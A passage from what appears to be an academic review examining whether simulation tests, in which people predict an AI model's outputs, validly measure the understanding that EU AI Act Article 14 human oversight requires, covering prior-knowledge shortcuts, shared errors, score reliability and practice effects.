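- (b) stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it.

The article doesn't require overseers to predict individual outputs or to know how the system computes them. Point (a) comes closest to requiring prediction, since nobody can notice unexpected performance without some idea of what to expect. But a loan officer could have that idea without being able to predict the model's decision on the next application. Knowing a model's limitations means knowing where it goes wrong, which simulation tests don't measure.

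The table matches four things an overseer does with the abilities and the parts of Article 14. The matches are approximate.

| Overseer's task | Main abilities | Article 14(4) | What a simulation score can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate failures | Predicting, assessing | (a) | Whether the person knows what the model will output, but not whether the person knows that the output is wrong |
| Notice an error | Recognizing, assessing | (a), (c) | Whether the person could spot a departure from the model's usual behaviour |
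| Judge whether the model's reasons are sound | Assessing, explaining | (c), loosely | Very little |
| Intervene | Intervening | (d), (e) | Very little |

The table omits designing because most overseers can leave it to developers. Intervening has a narrower meaning in the law than in Speith and colleagues' account. A developer who wants to make a model fairer has to know which parts to change. Anyone with the authority can press a stop button, so the overseer's difficulty is knowing when to press it.

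Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed it, without changing its wording, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The rules will apply to systems already on the market by those dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

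Regulators therefore have some time to decide how much understanding is enough, which they have not yet done. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organizations that use a system, have a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A separate rule on AI literacy, which the European Union also amended in 2026, does not require companies to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI regulator's guideline on human oversight, noted in December 2025 that the relevant technical standard was still under development. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists proper understanding of a system's capacities and limitations among the requirements of effective oversight. A provider that reported simulation scores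 would mostly be proving something the article doesn't ask for, although the scores are an obvious candidate for checking this requirement because they are inexpensive and produce a number.

### A clerk, an officer and an engineer

Three imaginary employees of the bank show that prediction and the other parts of understanding do not always occur together. The first two work with the bank's small formula for income, repayments and missed payments.

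Suppose a clerk has memorized the model's output for every application of the past ten years. He would score 100% on a simulation test made up of old applications, though his memory would not help him with a new applicant. He would also notice immediately if a faulty update made the model reject someone it had always approved. But suppose the model is wrong to count repayments double, and for ten years has rejected people who would have repaid. Those rejections would look normal to the clerk because they match what he memorized. To recognize them as mistakes, he would need to know who deserves a loan.

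An overseer who can predict a model's usual behavior is well placed to catch errors that depart from it. However, the overseer needs some independent standard of correctness to recognize a mistake that the model makes every time.

A loan officer might predict a lending model's decisions well from a wrong theory. Most of the bank's customers who have missed a payment rent their homes, and most of those who haven't are homeowners, so she believes that the model penalizes renters. She gets 85% of its decisions right, even though the model has no information about housing. If she wanted to check the model for unfairness, she would look at how it treats renters, and might report a rule that doesn't exist. If the model rejected a homeowner because someone recorded a missed payment by mistake, she would be surprised and might look into the case, but her theory wouldn't lead her to the payment record.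 And if the bank began lending to students, most of whom rent and have never missed a payment, she would expect the model to reject applicants it approves.

The bank then replaces its formula with a random forest of 100 decision trees, like the one in Cau and Spano's study. The engineer who built it can't work through 100 trees in her head, so she does no better on a simulation test than someone who guesses from common sense. But she knows that no applicant in the training data earned more than 10,000 a month. Decision trees sort applicants by thresholds taken from the training data, so the forest treats an income of 50,000 the same as an income of 10,000. It scores an applicant who earns 50,000 and repays 6,000 as if they earned 10,000 and spent more than half of it on debts. The engineer can warn the bank that the model will probably reject such applicants, even though they can easily afford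 a loan.

The engineer would make a good overseer but scores badly, which is evidence against the usual choice of test items more than against the premise. Her score doesn't show that she can't predict the model. Speith and colleagues only require a person to predict roughly what a system will do, and she can do that for a whole class of applicants. A test that included a few very high earners would have measured this ability.

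### Whether reliable prediction is enough

Someone might accept all this and still hold that an overseer needs only reliable prediction. On this view, the clerk and the officer fall short because their predictions fail on new kinds of applicant. An overseer who could predict the model's output for every possible application would know about each bad decision before the model made it. Since a model harms applicants only through its outputs, knowing the reasons for them as well would make no difference.

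This is a good argument about perfect prediction, but it assumes the overseer can tell a bad decision from a good one. If she can, and she already has the model's output, she can just compare it with her own judgment. Prediction is useful when she can't review every output or has to act before there is one. An officer with time to check 50 of the day's 1,000 applications will find more errors if she knows where the model tends to go wrong.

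Prediction is even more important for AI agents, because they take actions in sequence with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes Article 14(4) for assuming that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. If an agent has already sent a payment, a person who notices the error may be too late to reverse it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a framework for overseeing agents in advance, and argues that Article 14 would require providers to design for such oversight if reacting afterwards isn't effective enough.

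The main objection to relying on prediction is that people predict imperfectly, and their predictions may fail in the cases that matter. Suppose the model gets 50 of 1,000 loan applications wrong. One officer knows lending well and always expects the model to make the right decision. He predicts 950 outputs correctly, a score of 95%, but foresees none of the errors. A colleague has studied the model's weaknesses. She predicts 90% of its right decisions (855) and 80% of its wrong ones (40), for a score of 89.5%. She foresees 40 of the 50 errors but also raises 95 false alarms. A bank that chose its overseer by simulation score would choose the first officer, even though the second is better suited to the job.

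Hase and Bansal's design largely solves this problem. With equal numbers of right and wrong outputs in the test, the first officer would drop to 50% and his colleague would get 85%. But researchers can only balance a test with errors they already know about. Oversight also has to deal with failures nobody has seen yet, and how well a person predicts these depends on whether they correctly understand how the model works. The loan officer with the theory about renters would do well on a balanced test of the bank's existing customers and still be wrong about the students.

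A limited form of the premise is therefore true. Prediction is part of what overseers need when they have to anticipate failures or decide where to look, but it matters less when they can examine each output themselves. In both cases, they also need a standard for what the output should have been. And when the system's reasons may be unacceptable, they need to know those reasons. Even if April had predicted her rejection, she could still complain that the system held her sex against her.

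### Accurate predictions from the wrong rule

Baer and colleagues' experiment with highlighted curves gives some idea of how common it is for people, like the loan officer, to predict a model well and be wrong about what it does. Each curve was a line of 200 points that moved up and down at random, into which the researchers inserted a peak or a valley 30 points wide. The simulated AI put curves with an inserted peak in class A and those with an inserted valley in class B. The random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the highlight to know which one counted. The highlight showed the place but not the class, so participants still had to work out what to look for there.

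The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. Baer and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups, in which 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlight covered the inserted feature. Everyone practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI had used. Guessing would give an average accuracy of .500.

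| Correctness of highlight | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more. They suspect that highlights stop being useful below a threshold somewhere above 70%. Since every group saw highlights of some kind, the study can't show whether the poor ones were merely useless or misdirected people's attention.

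With fully correct highlights, some participants did very well and others stayed close to guessing, a split that isn't visible in the averages. In the two lowest groups, nobody scored above .75. Worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI at all.

In the group with fully correct highlights, 23 people scored at least .8 (16 out of 20). Of these, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one, and 2 reported no pattern. The wrong answers included the curve's overall trend and the position of the highlight. Luck can't plausibly explain most of these high scores, even though a 20-item score contains a fair amount of random error. Someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of scoring that high, so we would expect fewer than one such score from 51 people guessing. Most of the 11 who didn't name the right rule had therefore learned something, but it's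 unclear what.

The simulation score is still some evidence of understanding. Of the 28 people in the same group who scored below .8, only 2 named the right rule. From these counts, the correlation between scoring at least .8 and naming the rule is about .50, which is decent convergent evidence for such different measures. The score is much less trustworthy as a sign that a particular person understands. Of the 23 people who scored at least .8, 48% failed to name the rule, and with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 67%.

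The link was also weaker when the highlights were slightly off. In the 85% group, 17 people named the right rule, but only 8 of them scored at least .8. Someone who knows to look for a peak may still pick the wrong one if the highlight is misplaced. Baer and colleagues add that brief answers are hard to classify, and that a mention of "peaks" can count as correct without showing that the person fully understood. Their two coders initially agreed on 86.5% of the answers.

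They also suggest that some of the high scorers who described the rule incorrectly may have used the right one without being able to state it, because an abstract pattern in a curve is hard to put into words. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, or knowing that something is the case, from enabledness, or knowing how to do something. People can usually put comprehension into words, but skills that have become automatic, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to explain.

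Tacit skill would explain the two people who reported no pattern, but it is a less natural explanation for the nine who gave a definite but wrong answer. The whole study also took a median of about 12 minutes, which left little time for a skill to become automatic. Still, people sometimes misdescribe things they can do. Baer and colleagues suggest asking participants to think aloud or interviewing them afterwards. Researchers could also check by including curves on which the right rule and the popular wrong ones lead to different predictions.

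Even if the charitable reading is correct, being unable to put their understanding into words would limit people in some kinds of oversight. In Gaube and colleagues' account, an overseer who finds a problem she can't fix passes it on to the developers or a committee. A radiologist with only a tacit sense of when a scanning tool goes wrong can correct the report in front of her, but she can't tell the developers what to repair.

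Baer and colleagues' experiment did not test whether people who knew the rule were better at catching errors, because the simulated AI never made any. Its rule was the correct rule for the task, so anyone who understood the AI also knew the right answers. Real models sometimes learn a spurious pattern, and a faithful explanation then shows people a bad reason for the model's output. Baer and colleagues propose a follow-up that separately varies whether the AI and the explanation are correct, to find out whether people notice when either is wrong.

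### Feeling that one understands

Participants in the same study also rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. Averaged over the four groups, their ratings correlated at .65 to .83 with one another but at most .24 with how accurately they predicted the AI. Like the ratings of fake-review explanations that Naveed and colleagues collected, these ratings seem to reflect one general impression. The statements came from a widely used satisfaction scale that, according to Baer and colleagues, nobody has validated psychometrically.

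The ratings tracked accuracy somewhat better when the highlights were fully correct, with correlations of .28 to .43. But this was mostly due to the people who predicted well. Among those in that group who scored below .8, the correlations were between −.15 and .10, so their sense of understanding was almost unrelated to their accuracy. These subgroups are small, and the split is exploratory.

Worse explanations lowered people's confidence, but many still thought they understood the AI. In the group with fully correct highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness, 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness, 37% did, although average accuracy in both groups was close to guessing. That is about 38 of the 98 people in those two groups, of whom only 6 could name the rule. Hong and Roth similarly found that language models' explanations raised people's confidence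 far more than their accuracy. In a 2002 study cited by Speith and colleagues, people also overestimated how well they understood everyday objects, and realized this when they had to explain how the objects worked. Speith and colleagues conclude that self-reports are not a valid measure of the abilities that make up understanding.

Overseers still rely on this feeling. A loan officer with many applications to review will look harder at the decisions that puzzle her and pass over the ones that seem to make sense. A wrong explanation that makes a decision seem sensible gives her less reason to check it and puts her at risk of the over-reliance that Article 14 warns about. Nobody at the bank will tell her that the highlight on her screen is only 55% correct. The provider also couldn't find out whether she understands the model by asking her, since many people who could barely predict Baer and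 colleagues' AI would have said they understood it.

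## Task familiarity and other ways to predict a model without understanding it

A simulation test has a clear advantage over asking people whether they understand a model, because their predictions can be wrong. But people may predict a model correctly from general knowledge, like the former loan officer who knows lending but not the bank's model. If most correct answers come from such knowledge, then scores reflect a shortcut rather than an ability to predict the model, and the second premise of the validity argument is false.

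### The score of someone who ignores the model

Suppose a model chooses between two outputs and is right with probability a. A participant ignores the model, works out what she thinks is the right answer, and gives that as her prediction. She is right about the task with probability h. Her prediction matches the model's output if both are right or if both are wrong, since with only two options two wrong answers are the same answer. If her errors are independent of the model's, then

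expected score = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h).

With a = h = .9, the formula gives .81 + .01 = .82. She scores 82% without knowing anything about the model, so without a comparison group, such a score is no evidence that an explanation worked. With three or more classes, she and the model can give different wrong answers, so the formula gives an upper limit on her score.

If the researcher picks the items so that the model is right on half of them, a is .5 and the formula becomes .5h + .5(1 − h), which is .5 for any h. An expert and a novice who ignore the model would each score 50%. This is the reasoning behind balanced tests like Hase and Bansal's.

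### When people and models make the same mistakes

The formula assumes independent errors, but some items are hard for everyone. Suppose an applicant with a good income and no missed payments loses her job a month after getting a loan and stops repaying. The model approved her, and almost any loan officer would have done the same. A participant who knows about lending but nothing about the model will predict its output on this item correctly, even though the output was a mistake.

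Let h₁ be the participant's own accuracy on items the model gets right, and h₀ her accuracy on items it gets wrong. On a balanced test,

expected score = .5h₁ + .5(1 − h₀) = .5 + .5(h₁ − h₀).

If she is right on 95% of the first group and 65% of the second, she scores 65% without knowing anything about the model. For any mix of items, shared errors add 2a(1 − a)(h₁ − h₀) to the score she would get if her errors were independent of the model's. This is twice the covariance between her being right and the model being right. Athreya and Malladi (2026) derive this form in *More Accurate, Less Human* to compare people with vision models. Balancing the test stops rewarding people for knowing the right answers, but it also maximizes the effect of shared errors, because the term is largest when a = .5. In this example, shared errors add 15 points to her score on a balanced test and only 5.4 points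 on a test where the model is right 90% of the time.

Vision researchers measure how far two observers fail on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call this error consistency and compute it with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means that errors coincide only as often as expected by chance. On a balanced test with two options, a kappa of κ between the person's errors and the model's would give a score of .5 + κ/2. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports values between .15 and .45 for people and vision models, which would correspond to scores of 57.5% to 72.5%. These scores are only a rough guide, because kappa depends on the task and the mix of items.

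The overlap between people's errors and a model's also depends on the model. Athreya and Malladi compared 45 vision models with ten people who had identified objects from 80 silhouettes. The average kappa between two people was .489. Four commercial models matched or exceeded that value, but of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 fell below it. Researchers can't infer from a model's accuracy how closely its errors match people's, so they have to measure the overlap for the model they are explaining. Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted about 71% of the model's outputs on balanced census data before they saw any explanations, and shared errors may account for part of that accuracy.

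### Predicting that the AI will agree

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) provides direct evidence that people take this shortcut. Participants saw a photograph and guessed which of two categories, such as barn or flagpole, an image classifier had chosen. A control group of 76 people saw only the photographs and category names and got no feedback, so they could not learn how the classifier behaved. They predicted 85% of its correct answers and 33% of its errors.

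Someone who recognized every photograph and assumed that the classifier did too would get 100% and 0%. The control group's scores were much closer to this pattern than to guessing. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose more generally that people project their own beliefs onto an AI and then update them in response to an explanation. They require any theory of explanation to predict people's answers better than their prior beliefs alone would, and a simulation test needs the same comparison.

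Another 66 people in the 2021 experiment saw example photographs and heat maps of the areas that had influenced the classifier. They predicted more of its errors (44%) but fewer of its right answers (79%). Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the ratio of errors to right answers, which was two to one in this test. The table shows the scores on the test and the scores that the same rates would give with other ratios.

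| Items the classifier got right | Score without explanations | Score with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (the actual test) | 50% | 55% |
| 50% | 59% | 61% |
| 90% | 80% | 75% |

The explanations look helpful if the classifier is right on fewer than about 64% of the items, and harmful if it is right on more. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a different mix of right and wrong answers, which is plausible because they never learned whether their predictions were correct. The table also shows that on a balanced test the control group would still have scored 59%, 9 points above chance, without any information about the classifier. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by reporting people's scores separately for the items the model got right and the items it got wrong.

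### Language models that solved the task instead

The same shortcut appears when language models replace human participants. In Poché and colleagues' *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026, four language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers on six datasets, including film reviews, news stories and short biographies sorted by profession. The classifier was wrong on half of the items. With only a task description and the class names, and no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs, the language model still scored above .7 on several datasets. A predictor that always gave the true label would have scored .5, so a score of .7 means that the language model also matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

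Explanations helped little. For three of the four language models, the most useful kind, which listed concepts the classifier relied on, generally raised scores by one to three points. The fourth did worse with explanations than without. Any two conditions produced the same answer on 77% to 90% of items. The content of the explanation also seemed to matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that label. The average score was .712 with either method. Telling the language models to reproduce the classifier's output, even when their own answers differed, generally lowered scores.

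Balancing did work on one dataset of film reviews. With no examples, the language models gave the true label more than 90% of the time and matched the classifier on only about half of the items. They were taking the same shortcut, but it did not help them predict the classifier because they did not share its errors.

Poché and colleagues also tested a common remedy, replacing the class names with labels such as Class_0 and Class_1. A predictor who doesn't know which label means "surgeon" can't score well just by recognizing surgeons. But an explanation may reveal what the labels mean. To measure this effect, the team made a mock explanation that only named the class, so that "surgeon" appeared beside Class_0. Scores with it were .138 higher than with no explanation and .022 higher than with the best of the six real concept-based methods. When the class names were visible, the mock explanation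 changed scores by only .002. The comparison did not include feature attributions or written explanations.

Some of these lessons also apply to human participants. The arithmetic is the same for any predictor, and the photograph experiment shows that people, too, assume a model will agree with them. A person who reads "teeth" beside Category A can work out what the category is, so studies that hide labels from people also need a mock explanation for comparison.

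The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over. The language models had almost certainly been trained on these datasets or similar ones. They had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger language models might behave differently. They also answered each item in a separate request, whereas people get tired and learn as they go. Explanations rarely changed the language models' answers, but they did change the answers of the people who saw heat maps and examples.

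### Reading the answer off the explanation

An explanation can also reveal the model's output, as the attributions for the bank's loan application did. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) measured how much this helps people predict outputs, in an experiment with 335 participants and three models that used tabular data. Some participants learned from attribution bars, whose colour showed which of two outputs each attribute favoured. They then predicted the outputs for new cases, sometimes with the bars on screen and sometimes without. Others never saw an explanation. The table gives the percentage of outputs each group predicted correctly.

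| Model's task | Bars visible | Same people, bars hidden | Never saw an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of forest | 94.7% | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| Income | 85.8% | 79.7% | 68.4% |
| Wine quality | 83.8% | 66.7% | 61.3% |

The forest explanations were the most successful of the three in the first column, but once the bars were removed, people who had studied them did no better than people who had never had explanations. They had learned to read the bars but had learned nothing measurable about the forest model. People who had studied the income and wine explanations kept advantages of 11 and 5 points, respectively, though neither difference was significant when each dataset was tested separately.

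Reading an output off a chart is almost useless to an overseer, who can normally see the output itself. People's scores while viewing an explanation are evidence for premise 2 only if the explanation doesn't contain the answer.

### How people arrive at their predictions

Before the main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted. Without explanations, the students picked out a few attributes that seemed to matter and ignored the rest. With coloured attribution bars, they all eventually settled on roughly adding the bars and choosing the side with more. Importance bars, which show how much an attribute mattered but not in which direction, led to more varied strategies. Some students recalled earlier cases with similar values on the most important attributes. Others worked out a direction for each attribute and then added. A few looked for patterns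 in the bars alone, which is a mistake because an attribute's importance depends on its value. One stopped using the bars because "sometimes it was wrong anyway".

The team wrote each strategy as a small computer model of memory and choice, then found the one that best fitted each participant in the main experiment. About 14% of participants appeared to be guessing. Everyone else who had attribution bars on screen fitted the adding strategy. When the bars disappeared, only 32% to 65% still did, depending on the dataset, and the rest fitted the strategy of people who had never seen an explanation. Among those with importance bars on screen, 22% to 35% fitted a strategy that does not use the bars.

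In their experiment on wine and mushrooms, Rawshan and colleagues found that some people used a lazier shortcut. When they had to reverse a classification, they repeated a change they had made on an earlier item. People who had learned from rules did this on about 43% of items, according to the fitted model. It was the least accurate strategy, but it sometimes worked, and a repetition that happens to work is scored the same as a change based on the rule.

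These percentages are less certain than they look, because they come from models fitted to people's answers. On a standard measure that penalizes complicated models, a small neural network with no theory of human reasoning fitted the attribution group's answers better than the strategy models. The think-aloud sessions are stronger evidence that the strategies exist, but not of how common they are.

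### Subject, format and test familiarity

Knowing the subject helps people predict a model on items where its output matches ordinary judgement, and hinders them where it doesn't. Yang and colleagues had seven raters judge whether they could tell each pair of image categories apart. Participants were better at predicting the classifier's right answers on the more familiar pairs, but worse at predicting its errors. An expert could therefore score above or below a novice on the same model, depending on which items the test includes.

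Hiding the labels may not completely remove this knowledge. In the *CoAX* experiment, the income model's outputs had neutral names, but its inputs included age, education and marriage. People who never saw an explanation did better on this model than on the other two. The three models also differed in other ways, so this result is only suggestive.

Familiarity with the format also affects how well people read an explanation. An analyst who reads attribution charts every day will find them easier than a nurse who has never seen one. But someone used to charts in which red means danger may misread a red bar that only means "towards Type 1". Many people struggle with these displays at first. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 165 people who failed a short comprehension check, a third of everyone who took it or went on to the study, and Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300, or 47%. The scores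 in both studies therefore come from people who could read the display after a brief tutorial.

In a comparison of explanation methods, if-then rules may have an early advantage over attribution charts because most people have seen such rules before. That advantage might disappear after a week of use at the bank. If one format's comprehension check is harder, the people who pass it will tend to be more able, which gives that format's group an advantage unrelated to the explanations.

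Participants may also know how researchers build simulation tests. In the photograph experiment, anyone who knew that the model got two-thirds of the items wrong could have recognized each object, chosen the other category and scored 67%, compared with 55% for the group with explanations. On a balanced test this strategy would score only 50%, but a participant who knows about the balance can still use it on the items that look hardest. Expecting a trick can also lower scores, if participants predict errors on easy items.

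### Comparing experts with novices item by item

Educational testers check for differential item functioning, which an item shows if people in two groups who have the same level of the attribute being tested have different chances of getting it right. A researcher could check for this by giving loan officers and novices a 20-item simulation test and comparing only people with the same total score. These invented figures are for people who got 14 items right.

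| Item | Officers correct | Novices correct |
|---|---|---|
| The model rejects an applicant who spends half of his income on debts | 90% | 60% |
| The model rejects an applicant with no debts because of one missed payment | 40% | 70% |

The officers' odds of getting the first item right are 9 to 1 and the novices' are 1.5 to 1, a ratio of 6. On the second item the ratio is about 0.3. The standard Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines an item's ratios across all levels of total score, and a result near 1 means the item works the same way for both groups. The officers seem to be answering from lending practice, which helps when the model follows it and hurts when it doesn't. These effects largely cancel out in the total score, so the groups could have the same average even if the test measures something different in each.

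Matching people by total score only works if most items are fair. If lending knowledge helped on every item, the officers' totals would rise and no single item would stand out. A researcher could instead match people by their scores on an invented model that neither group knows anything about. The method also usually needs a couple of hundred people or more in each group, far more than the 32 students in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

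The groups can differ even when the item is sound. Officers might do better because they learned more about the model from the explanation, perhaps by grasping at once why debts count double. To find out, the researcher would need to test officers who hadn't seen the explanation. If those officers do just as well, the advantage comes from what officers already knew.

### Whether to remove prior knowledge

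Researchers can avoid the problem by using an abstract task, such as the random curves in Baer and colleagues' study. People can score reliably above chance on such a task only by using what the study gives them. The wine and mushroom experiment was partly abstract, using labels such as "Type 1" in place of "poisonous".

The objection to abstract tasks is that real overseers know their field and ought to use that knowledge. A radiologist who set aside her medical training would be worse at overseeing a scanning tool. Evidence also suggests that some explanations work by drawing on prior knowledge. In the photograph experiment, heat maps helped people most with the classifier's errors on familiar categories. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, so when a heat map highlights a weathervane more than the building, they have reason to suspect a mistake. Example photographs were most useful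 for predicting the classifier's correct answers on unfamiliar categories. Every category in an abstract task is unfamiliar, so a researcher who used one might conclude that examples are better than heat maps, which could be false in a hospital, where the staff know the categories.

This is a good reason to test people on realistic tasks, but it doesn't justify giving them credit for predictions they make without considering the model. An overseer can use her knowledge of the field to judge the model's outputs, but if she also uses it to guess them, she won't foresee mistakes that she wouldn't make herself.

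Researchers can separate these two uses while keeping the realistic task by asking participants for their own answer to each item as well as their prediction of the model's. A correct prediction proves little when the participant's own answer matches the model's output. Items where the two differ provide much better evidence for premise 2, because someone who assumes the model agrees with them will always get those items wrong. The photograph experiment did not collect people's own answers, but the classifier's errors are a fair substitute, since people are usually good at recognizing everyday objects. On those items, the explanations raised correct predictions from 33% to 44%, which is still below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

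## Score reliability and learning across sessions

Luck affects simulation scores even when nobody takes a shortcut. Suppose a participant has learned nothing about a model and guesses on a 20-item test with two possible outputs. Her true score, the average she would get over a very large number of similar tests, is .5, but on a single test she might easily get 8 items right, or 13. The standard error is the typical size of such deviations. For a person with true score p on a test of k items, it is

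√(p(1 − p)/k),

which comes to .11 for p = .5 and k = 20. About one guesser in 17 would score .70 or higher. With 16 items, the length of Hase and Bansal's shorter test, the standard error is .125. Halving the .11 would take 80 items.

For the third premise of the validity argument to hold, scores must be stable despite such luck, and researchers must be able to tell what people learn from an explanation apart from what they learn by taking part in the study.

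### Reliability within one sitting

Whether a standard error of .11 matters depends on how much people really differ. If their true scores range from .5 to 1, the test can still sort them fairly well, but if everyone's true score is between .5 and .6, most of the differences in scores are luck. A formula known as KR-21 (Kuder-Richardson formula 21) estimates reliability from the number of items k, the mean score M and the standard deviation S:

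reliability = k/(k − 1) × (1 − M(1 − M)/(kS²)).

The fraction on the right compares the variance that luck would produce with the variance in the actual scores.

Baer and colleagues did not report the reliability of their 20-item test of highlighted curves, but their published means and standard deviations allow an estimate. With fully correct highlights, the mean was .690 and the standard deviation .237, so the estimate is 20/19 × (1 − .2139/1.1234), or .85. The table gives the same calculation for all four groups, and its last column gives the square root of the reliability, which is the highest correlation the scores could be expected to have with any other measure.

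| Correctness of highlight | Estimated reliability | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .85 | .92 |
| 85% | .67 | .82 |
| 70% | .29 | .54 |
| 55% | .21 | .46 |

KR-21 assumes that all items are equally hard, and it underestimates reliability when they aren't. Some of these curves probably were harder than others, because the random part of a curve could partly hide the peak or valley that counted. The estimates are also imprecise because each group had about 50 people. The true reliability in the two weakest groups could be anywhere from zero to about .55.

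Reliability fell as the highlights became less correct because participants' scores became more alike, not because the test itself got worse. At 55% correctness, the standard deviation was .125, barely more than the .11 expected from guessing, so there was little true variation to measure. A longer test would help only where people have learned different amounts. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the test would need about 39 items to reach a reliability of .80 in the 85% group, and nearly 200 in the 70% group.

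Low reliability also changes how to read the weak link between people's accuracy and their own sense of understanding. Random error shrinks correlations, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

With fully correct highlights, self-ratings correlated with accuracy at .28 to .43. If the true relationship and the reliability of the ratings were the same in every group, the observed correlations should have been roughly .25 to .38 at 85% correctness, .16 to .25 at 70% and .14 to .21 at 55%. With 50 people, the margin of error of a correlation is about .28, so the near-zero results in the 70% and 55% groups are no evidence that the relationship had disappeared. The 85% group is more informative because its scores were fairly reliable, yet most of its correlations were also close to zero.

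### Reliability from one occasion to the next

KR-21 uses scores from only one sitting, so it can't show whether people who do well today would do well next week. For ordinary ability tests, *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (2024) examined this by combining 1,288 correlations between first and later scores, from 205 studies with 87,408 participants. Hase and Bansal tested ten people twice, but with a different task each time, so the scores can't show stability.

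Measures of oversight also lack evidence that individual scores are reliable. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) proposes a way to score how well people cope when an AI becomes unreliable, but leaves the reliability of individual scores to future studies with more episodes of unreliability per person.

An experiment on coding agents suggests that reliability can be low. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw an agent through two rounds of three programming tasks. One task in each round contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Of the 35 people with results for both defects, 16 resolved only one. Combined with the totals for each round, this implies that 6 resolved both and 13 resolved neither, a correlation between rounds of only about .11. Resolving the first defect therefore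 poorly predicted resolving the second, partly because the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

A score based on both defects would have a reliability of about .20. Even if simulation scores had a reliability of .85 and understanding determined oversight completely, the two scores would correlate at only about .41. A researcher who wants to test whether simulation scores predict oversight needs many defects per overseer as well as many simulation items.

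### Why scores change between sessions

Suppose a loan officer scores 60% on a simulation test one Monday and 70% the next. She may have learned more about the model. She may also have learned the test, for example how to read the screen and how long to spend on each item. If the items were the same, she may have remembered some of them and thought about them between sessions. Tiredness and forgetting would lower her score. The 60% may also just have been bad luck.

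People with unusually high or low scores usually score closer to the mean next time, because the luck that affected their first score tends not to repeat. This regression to the mean is stronger when reliability is low. In Baer and colleagues' 70% group, where the mean was .544 and the reliability about .29, someone who scored .75 could expect about .60 on an equivalent test. Researchers who retrained only the lowest scorers would see an improvement even if the training had no effect.

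*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* sorts the reasons for improvement on repeated ability tests into three groups: a real increase in the ability, less influence from irrelevant factors, and skills or strategies that help only with that test. If a participant scores higher because she is calmer and understands the instructions better, her improvement belongs in the second group. Her second score may be more valid than her first, but the improvement is not evidence that the explanation she read between the tests helped her.

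These practice effects are well established for cognitive tests. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of ways to produce new test items, cites meta-analyses that found average gains of .37 to .42 standard deviations when people repeat an identical test and .22 to .23 when they take an alternate version. A gain of .40 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. If the alternate items differ only on the surface, the gain is often nearly as large as with identical ones. A loan application with a new name and a slightly different income would probably count as a surface change.

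Gains from retaking a test are larger after short intervals but can remain noticeable for years, and they add up over repeated attempts. Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, followed 4,726 candidates for law-enforcement jobs who retook identical tests, and found significant gains from the first attempt to the second and again from the second to the third. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, combined 786 outcomes from 122 studies and found that scores levelled off at about the third test. Researchers could therefore give participants two warm-up tests on an unrelated model, so that most of the learning about the test happens before the study begins.

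Practice effects on simulation tests may be larger or smaller than .40 standard deviations. With the spread of scores in Baer and colleagues' four groups, a gain of that size would be 5 to 9.5 percentage points. Most explanation methods in Hase and Bansal's experiment produced smaller gains.

### The comparison group that Hase and Bansal left out

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants got explanations, a second look at the examples, and a second try at the same items. Someone who had struggled with an item about a self-employed applicant could look for self-employed people among the examples the second time, even without an explanation. In the counterfactual test, participants got explanations and a second try. Hase and Bansal attributed the whole change in scores to the explanations.

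The researchers had good reason to repeat the items, because new ones might have been easier or harder, which would have changed the scores too. They also argued that regression to the mean did not produce their main results, since the groups with the largest gains had mostly started above average. But neither repeating the items nor this argument rules out the possibility that practice raised the scores.

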